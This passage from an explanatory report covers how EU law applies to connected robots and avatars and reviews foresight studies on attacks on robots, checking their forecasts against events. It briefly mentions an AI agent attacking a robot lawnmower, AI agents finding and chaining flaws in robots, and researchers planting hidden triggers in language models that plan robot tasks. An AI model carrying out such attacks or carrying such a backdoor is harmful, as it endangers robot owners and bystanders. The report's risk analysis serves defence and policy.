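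The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to repair flaws "without delay", but it sets no fixed deadline for doing so. A fixed deadline would be easier to enforce and might have shortened the twenty weeks that SharkNinja took, but it could also push makers to release repairs before checking that the robot still moves safely. A sensible compromise would be a short deadline for a temporary measure, such as switching off remote control, and a longer one for the tested repair.

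With such measures, makers can probably keep up with AI-enabled attacks on connected robots that they still support, but not on robots that are offline and forgotten. The law will do little for those sold before December 2027.

### Which rules apply to an avatar

Suppose a hotel in Vienna buys a new wheeled robot with two arms in September 2028. An employee in another city steers it with a headset. The robot's screen shows an animated face, and software changes the employee's voice. At night, a language model answers guests without a human operator.

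The law has no single category for this avatar, so different laws cover different parts of it. The Machinery Regulation applies to the body. It requires that a lost wireless connection not create a hazard, and that using one control position block the others, except for their stop controls. If an intruder could steer the robot while the employee was also steering it, the robot would not meet the second requirement. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the robot's software and any cloud service from its maker that the robot depends on. The headset is a separate product, and its maker is responsible for its security.

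The AI Act's transparency rules cover the face and voice. At night, guests must be told that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of software that generates synthetic speech have to mark its output so that machines can detect it. Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Guests can't hear this mark, and none of these rules gives them a way to check who is steering the robot during the day.

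The Machinery Regulation does not cover a purely digital avatar, such as an AI salesperson in a video stream, because it has no moving parts. The Cyber Resilience Act may not cover it either if the seller uses it only as an online service. The transparency rules still apply when the avatar addresses people in the EU.

None of these laws makes the avatar a legal person, so it can't be liable if it injures a guest. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under it, a maker can be liable for failing to provide security updates, even if a hacker also contributed to the injury. But if the intruder got in because a receptionist gave a caller the password, the robot may not have been defective, and the guest would probably have to claim against the hotel.

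## What foresight studies have said about attacks on robots

Foresight studies correctly predicted that robots would give criminals and spies a way into people's homes. There is no well-documented case of their most violent scenarios, such as terrorists using driverless cars as weapons. Many other predictions are too vague to check because the studies mostly describe what could happen without estimating how likely it is.

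A foresight study examines possible futures in a structured way to help people prepare, not to predict which future will happen. But it can still direct attention to the wrong dangers, which matters when governments use it to choose research projects and plan defences.

### How the studies produce their warnings

In horizon scanning, researchers search trend reports, patents and research programmes for early signs of new technologies and threats. In a Delphi survey, experts answer questions separately over several rounds, each building on the one before. In a scenario workshop, small groups imagine a change and work out its consequences. For example, a group might ask what would happen if most care homes used robots. A direct consequence might be that one carer supervises ten robots from another building. An indirect consequence might be that a thief who steals the carer's password can control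 all ten.

The results depend on who takes part. A programmer may think of a stolen password, while a nurse may think of a robot that lets go of a patient. A high score shows that the participants are worried about an attack, but none of these methods measures how often attacks happen.

### Driverless cars as weapons

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues published a report on malicious uses of AI over roughly the next five years. They expected attackers to interfere with cyber-physical systems (computer-controlled machinery), for example by making driverless cars crash.

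In February 2019, University College London held a two-day workshop on AI and crime over the next 15 years. The 31 delegates included 14 academics, 10 people from the public sector, such as police and government, and 7 from companies. They rated 18 kinds of threat by four criteria:

- Harm to victims or society.
- Criminal profit, which includes any criminal aim, such as spreading terror.
- Achievability, meaning how feasible the crime would be.
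- Difficulty of defeat, meaning how hard it would be to prevent, detect or make unprofitable.

Six teams wrote the threats on sticky notes and sorted them on a separate grid for each criterion. The columns ran from −3 to +3, with one space at each end and four in the middle, so a team could call only one threat the most harmful. The organisers averaged the scores, put them on a common scale and calculated:

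severity = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

The first sum stands for how likely the crime is to succeed and the second for how bad it would be. Taking the smaller one keeps a terrible but nearly impossible crime from reaching the top, as these invented scores show:

| Threat | Achievability | Difficulty of defeat | Harm | Profit | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
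| Fairly easy and fairly serious | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Devastating but hard to carry out | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Six threats ranked worst: fake audio and video of real people, driverless vehicles used as weapons, phishing messages tailored to each victim, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news.

Delegates thought driverless vehicles would let one terrorist carry out several attacks without recruiting drivers. They rated this as very harmful and highly achievable, although the attacker would have to override the vehicles' safety systems. They also considered it relatively easy to stop, because barriers and traffic restrictions work whether or not a car has a driver. The scenario covers terrorists who hijack other people's cars as well as those who buy a car and alter it. Better security on the manufacturer's servers would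 help against hijacking but might not stop someone from altering their own car.

Delegates imagined that disruption of AI-controlled systems could cause power cuts, gridlocked traffic and failures in food deliveries. They gave such disruption a lower score for achievability because an attacker would typically need detailed knowledge of the system or access to it. VicOne's flyer and the AI agent's attack on the Hookii lawnmower showed that this obstacle is smaller for robots than the delegates thought.

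Military robots and autonomous attack drones were in the middle group. "Burglar bots", small machines that criminals would push through a letterbox or cat flap to fetch keys, were in the lowest group, partly because a cage behind the letterbox would stop them.

Delegates had to rank the 18 threats against each other on the grid, so some threat had to come first even if all were minor. They also tended to rate harm to many people above severe harm to one person. A hijacked care robot that injures its user would therefore probably have scored low, although its maker should treat the attack as one of the worst possible.

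ENISA has also published lists of the ten main threats it expects by 2030, which include human error and outdated equipment in cyber-physical systems. This description covers old factory robots without security updates, but it also covers other equipment, such as water pumps, so the lists offer little guidance on robots in particular.

### Humanoids as AI models imagined them

The Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future had a foresight method that took experts a lot of work. It wanted to know whether AI could do the slowest part, thinking up consequences. Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues (2025) tested this by studying humanoid robots in *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's*. They divided society into 20 areas, such as healthcare, logistics and security, and gave AI models a description of each area and of the robots. OpenAI's GPT o1 listed possible effects in two runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet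 did a third run, which the team designed to find effects the first two had missed, including harms.

The resulting warnings include large-scale cyberattacks on robot networks, criminals who reprogram robots, and "shadow networks" of compromised machines. The models' output also included the possibility that armies could use civilian humanoids for covert operations.

Avatars play a larger part here than in most foresight studies. The models predicted that humanoids would act as physical stand-ins for people elsewhere, that people would become emotionally attached to them, and that criminals would use robots to commit crimes anonymously. One of the first ideas on trust was that avatars could help business partners check things remotely, which works only if nobody has forged what the avatar shows them.

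The list for collaboration and trust shows how much the answers depended on the question. Of its 39 entries, 5 come from the first run, 6 from the second and 28 from the third. Every entry about an attack comes from the third run, so someone who had stopped after two runs might have concluded that the AI's answers contained no security problem.

The same list also shows why people should check such output. The AI-generated commentary gives the third run's share of the entries as 45%, but 28 of 39 is 72%. Björkroth and colleagues deliberately left questionable results in the report so that readers could judge the method, which also lets readers find errors like this one.

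They conclude that the AI identified effects more comprehensively than experts had with the same method. But the quality of the results is harder to compare than their length, and the team did not ask outside experts to review them, although the committee's earlier study had. The models may also have repeated old ideas, since their training data probably included earlier reports about criminal robots.

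Claude also scored each area on a scale up to 20 and gave security 10 points, which represents an economic effect of over €1 billion a year in a country of 5 million people. The score combines benefits, such as robots that respond to emergencies, with harms, such as hacking, so it doesn't measure the danger of attacks.

### Care robots and drones in 2035

On 8 December 2025, the Innovation Lab of Europol, the EU's police agency, published a 48-page report that combines an account of how criminals and police use unmanned systems with imagined scenes from 2035. Riehle (2026), in *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*, writes that the report describes 2022 as a turning point, when organised crime began using such machines in the air, on the ground and under water. These machines mostly belong to the criminals, so this is evidence that robots are used as weapons and smuggling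 tools, not that they are attacked.

Hart's *Europol imagines robot crime waves in 2035* describes care robots that attackers hijack to spy on families, collect sensitive information, manipulate patients or groom children. Hackers might also steal data from driverless vehicles and drones or use them as weapons. In another imagined scene, people who have lost their jobs to automation attack robots in the street, a kind of attack that a security update can't prevent.

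Some of the stranger ideas have a sound technical basis. Europol's researchers warn that a robot in police custody might "record, steal, destroy or escape". A seized robot with its own mobile-phone connection could keep sending video to whoever controls it. The Bluetooth attack on Unitree's G1 can spread between robots within Bluetooth range, so an infected G1 could infect others in the same evidence room. Police could prevent both problems by storing robots in a room that blocks radio signals.

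Police also need to know who was in control. Unmanned Airspace's *Europol sets out the future of drone use and threats* quotes advice to keep a captured drone as intact as possible, because its data may identify the operator. That data is even more important after a hijacking, because the registered owner may be innocent.

Two roboticists who spoke to The Verge accepted some of these predictions. Martim Brandão of King's College London found it plausible that criminals would use hacked home and care robots for surveillance and blackmail, and noted that similar incidents had already happened. He was less confident about terrorists using drones scavenged from war zones, or about violence against robots, because he knew of no evidence of either. Giovanni Luca Masala of the University of Kent said that the number of robots in 2035 would also depend on cost, demand and mass production. He still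 agreed with Europol's overall recommendations, including more training and better equipment.

Brandão's main objection was that Europol had left out the police. He worried more about police and intelligence agencies exploiting flaws in robots than about terrorists doing so. An agency that keeps a flaw secret for its own use also leaves it open to criminals, which makes everyone less secure.

Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, consulted more than 200 experts for *Cybersecurity scenarios 2035* (2026), in work that included eight workshops, two surveys and 22 interviews. The team chose eight drivers of change, worked out different ways each might develop, and combined these into four possible worlds. If each driver had four possible outcomes, there would be 65,536 combinations. The four scenarios are therefore examples, and Traficom expects the real 2035 to resemble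 a mixture of them.

| Scenario | State of the world | Threats to robots or avatars |
|---|---|---|
| Torchbearer | The EU regulates strictly and AI develops slowly | No specific attack on robots |
| Fragmentation | Alliances weaken and insecure devices spread | Criminals build lifelike fake avatars from leaked data, and false location signals disrupt transport |
| Two Realms | American and Chinese blocs confront each other | State hackers try to poison the AI in combat drones, and attack farm machines to disrupt food supplies |
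| Data Empires | Technology companies outgrow governments | Criminals combine data from home robots and other devices into convincing copies of people |

The drones in Two Realms come from wars between the blocs' allies, but the EU also uses them for border control and police work. An attacker who poisoned them in wartime could therefore cause harm much later and far from the battlefield. The mechanism is realistic because researchers have already planted hidden triggers in the language models that plan robots' tasks, although they did not test it on combat drones.

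The scenarios are most useful for testing a threat model. A company that makes robot tractors might plan only for thieves, who are the more likely danger in Data Empires. In Two Realms, it would also face a state that can infiltrate its suppliers and wait until harvest to stop the machines. Separate credentials for each tractor would help in both scenarios. Only Two Realms gives the company a strong reason to make sure farmers can drive the tractors by hand during an attack.

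### A survey error and two artificial coders

CRANE, a British research network for cybersecurity, used all three methods to decide which research to fund. *Technology Trends and Horizon-Scanning Report 1* (Joinson, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) looks five to ten years ahead and documents its steps in enough detail for readers to see the strengths and weaknesses of its results.

Two researchers collected more than 80 technologies from sources such as consultancies' trend reports and government research programmes, and the team reduced these to 63. The researchers used AI tools to help group the technologies and to draft descriptions and dates for mainstream adoption, which they then edited. The date for fully autonomous driving is 2045 to 2055, far beyond the study's horizon, although the team says it moved such distant technologies to a separate watch list. Attacks could start before then,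 since driverless taxis already carry passengers.

In the first survey, 44 people, mostly British academics, ranked the technologies in each group by their likely effect on cybersecurity. Joinson and colleagues then selected those with a high average rank and those that at least 10% of people had put first. The robotics group had seven entries, so each would have come first about 14% of the time even if everyone had answered at random. The 10% rule alone would therefore have excluded very few. The team accounted for this by judging small groups more strictly.

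Four robot technologies reached the second survey: multi-purpose robots, space robots, delivery drones and fully autonomous driving. Exoskeletons did not, although Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found dangerous flaws in the one they tested in 2026. The CRANE team concedes that technologies it dropped may still matter soon.

The second survey drew 26 responses. People scored each technology from 1 to 5 for how much new security research it needed and how far attackers could exploit it. A coding error left out driverless cars, so the team asked ten people to score only those. Driverless cars and delivery drones both scored high on both questions, but the result for cars is much less reliable because each person's score had more effect on the average and the ten people had no other technologies to compare cars with.

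Both results also have limits. A technology can need more research because it is dangerous or because few people have studied it. The survey included no questions about how many people an attack would hurt or how likely one was.

The team then held two workshops in London, one on AI with 21 participants and one on robotics with 19. Participants invented newspaper headlines from the future, asked "what if" questions and mapped the consequences. Two people analysed the notes and grouped them into seven themes, one of which was robots in everyday social settings.

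Under this theme, the study's participants pointed out that robots carry cameras and microphones through homes, hospitals and offices, where they record people who never agreed to it. A robot's "cute" appearance could hide surveillance, and people who trust a robot might let it manipulate them. An owner can read the privacy settings in an app, but a visitor may not know that the robot is recording. The team therefore calls for security that people who don't own the robot can also understand, and for ways to recognise when a robot is trying to manipulate someone.

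Participants also worried about weaknesses that affect a whole swarm, and the team argues that existing security methods are poorly suited to groups of mobile robots. The concern is reasonable, but "swarm" can refer to systems that need different defences. Drones that adjust to each other's positions need a way to detect a false neighbour, while robot vacuums that only share a cloud service need separate credentials.

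Discussions often stayed this general, and Joinson and colleagues say that they needed further work to turn them into specific research questions. For part of this, they used AI. They asked Claude to play two coders with different priorities, who rated how strongly each of the seven themes depended on each of five research gaps. The two coders' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.953. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

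κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of ratings on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa cannot exceed p₀. With 35 combinations to rate, two disagreements would lower p₀ to 33/35, or 0.943, which is already too low, so the coders must have disagreed exactly once.

Both coders were the same AI model and probably shared the same misunderstandings, so this figure shows that the model was consistent but doesn't show that its ratings were right. The same figure from two people working independently would be impressive, because it would suggest that the rating rules were clear. A human researcher also checked the ratings, which is better evidence, but the report doesn't give the number that person would have changed.

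Two of the eight strongest links involved the robot theme, connecting it with security that adapts as systems change and with security designed around people. The team used the results to help develop CRANE's first call for funding, so the ratings may influence which robot research gets money. The team concluded that the most valuable insights still came from the workshops and surveys rather than from AI.

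### How the studies compare

The studies asked different people about different dangers, so their results can't simply be added up.

| Study | Horizon | Participants | Robot as victim or weapon | Avatars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University College London workshop (2019) | 2034 | 31 delegates | Mostly a weapon, though a hijacked vehicle is both | Fake audio and video of people |
| Björkroth and colleagues (2025) | About 2045 | Five researchers and two AI models | Both | Robots as remote stand-ins |
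| Europol (2025) | 2035 | Europol's Innovation Lab | Both | None that Hart reports |
| Traficom (2026) | 2035 | More than 200 experts | Mostly a victim | Fake digital copies of people |
| Joinson and colleagues (2026) | 2031 to 2036 | 44 and 26 survey responses, and 19 people in the robotics workshop | Mostly a victim, sometimes a spy | Only AI imitations of the dead, in the first list |

Who can counter an attack depends on whether the robot is the target or the weapon. A manufacturer can protect its delivery drones from hijackers, but it can't stop a gang from building its own drone, so police need barriers, detectors and nets. Counting every warning about criminal drones as a warning about hacked robots would greatly overstate how much attention these studies pay to hacking.

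Outside the Finnish humanoid study, these studies contain little about remotely operated robots, the kind of avatar through which an attacker can most directly injure someone. Even the Finnish study's ideas concern crimes that people commit through their own avatars more than attacks on other people's avatars. None of the studies lists forged feedback to a surgeon among its main threats, although researchers had already attacked a surgical robot's control link in 2015.

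The studies also influence one another. Researchers read the same trend reports and news stories, and AI models train on those same sources. Five studies that mention hijacked drones are therefore weaker evidence than five groups reaching the idea independently.

### Expectations and events

By December 2026, some of the expectations had come true, at least in part:

| Expectation | What has happened | Assessment |
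|---|---|---|
| AI will produce convincing impersonations of real people (London workshop, 2019) | Merchants cloned an actress's face and voice for sales videos in 2025 | Met |
| Attackers will use AI to probe many systems for weaknesses (London workshop, 2019) | AI agents find and combine flaws in robots and cloud services | Met in tests |
| Attackers will target networks of humanoids (Finnish parliament, 2025) | Researchers showed that attacks can pass between Unitree robots | Partly met, in demonstrations |
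| Attackers will spy through home and care robots (Europol, 2025) | Strangers hijacked robot vacuums in 2024 | Met for home robots, but before the forecast |
| Attackers will manipulate people through care robots (Europol, 2025) | A researcher could read millions of conversations with small social robots | No documented case of manipulation |
| Terrorists will use driverless vehicles as weapons (London workshop, 2019) | No well-documented case | Not met so far |
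| State hackers will poison combat drones' AI (Traficom, 2026) | Armies jam and spoof drones, which is a different attack | Not met so far |
| Robot failures will become systemic (CRANE, 2026) | Single flaws have exposed hundreds of thousands of vacuums | Too vague to check |

The vacuum hijackings happened more than a year before Europol's report, so its warning about home robots extended a known problem. The London delegates deserve more credit for expecting convincing impersonations in 2019, when the technology was much weaker. They were unsure whether AI-driven cyberattacks were achievable, and tests of current AI agents have largely settled that question.

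The unmet expectations aren't necessarily wrong. The London workshop looked ahead to about 2034, and Traficom published its scenarios only in May 2026. The five years covered by Brundage and colleagues' forecast have passed, however, and the best-documented attacks on other people's robots involve vacuums and robot dogs, not crashed cars. Researchers have shown that driverless vehicles' sensors can be misled, so the forecast may have been right about the weakness but wrong about how soon someone would exploit it.

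A predicted attack may also never happen because people acted on the warning. If the changes carmakers made after the Jeep hijacking prevent a later attack, a forecast of that attack will look wrong even though the danger was real.

Vague wording is a more serious problem because it makes a forecast impossible to test. If a study says that attackers "could" hijack care robots, nothing that happens by 2035 can prove it wrong. RAND's paper on mass takeovers has the same weakness. A testable forecast would name an event, a date and a probability. For example, a group might estimate a 40% chance that, by the end of 2030, a court in the EU will convict someone of hijacking a home robot.

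Forecasters often score such statements with the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. The 40% forecast would score 0.36 if a court convicted someone and 0.16 if none did. One result is little evidence of how accurate a group's forecasts are, but after 50 such forecasts the group could check whether events it gave a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time. It would still have to allow for attacks that nobody notices or reports.

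Even with precise forecasts, foresight studies would still need scenarios, because a group can assign a probability only to an event that someone has thought of. The studies contain little about some of the most ordinary causes of trouble, such as those behind Azdoufal's accidental access to DJI vacuums and SharkNinja's slow repair. Such cases are undramatic, but a workshop could find more of them by inviting repair technicians, customer-service staff and people who live with robots, and asking them what already goes wrong.
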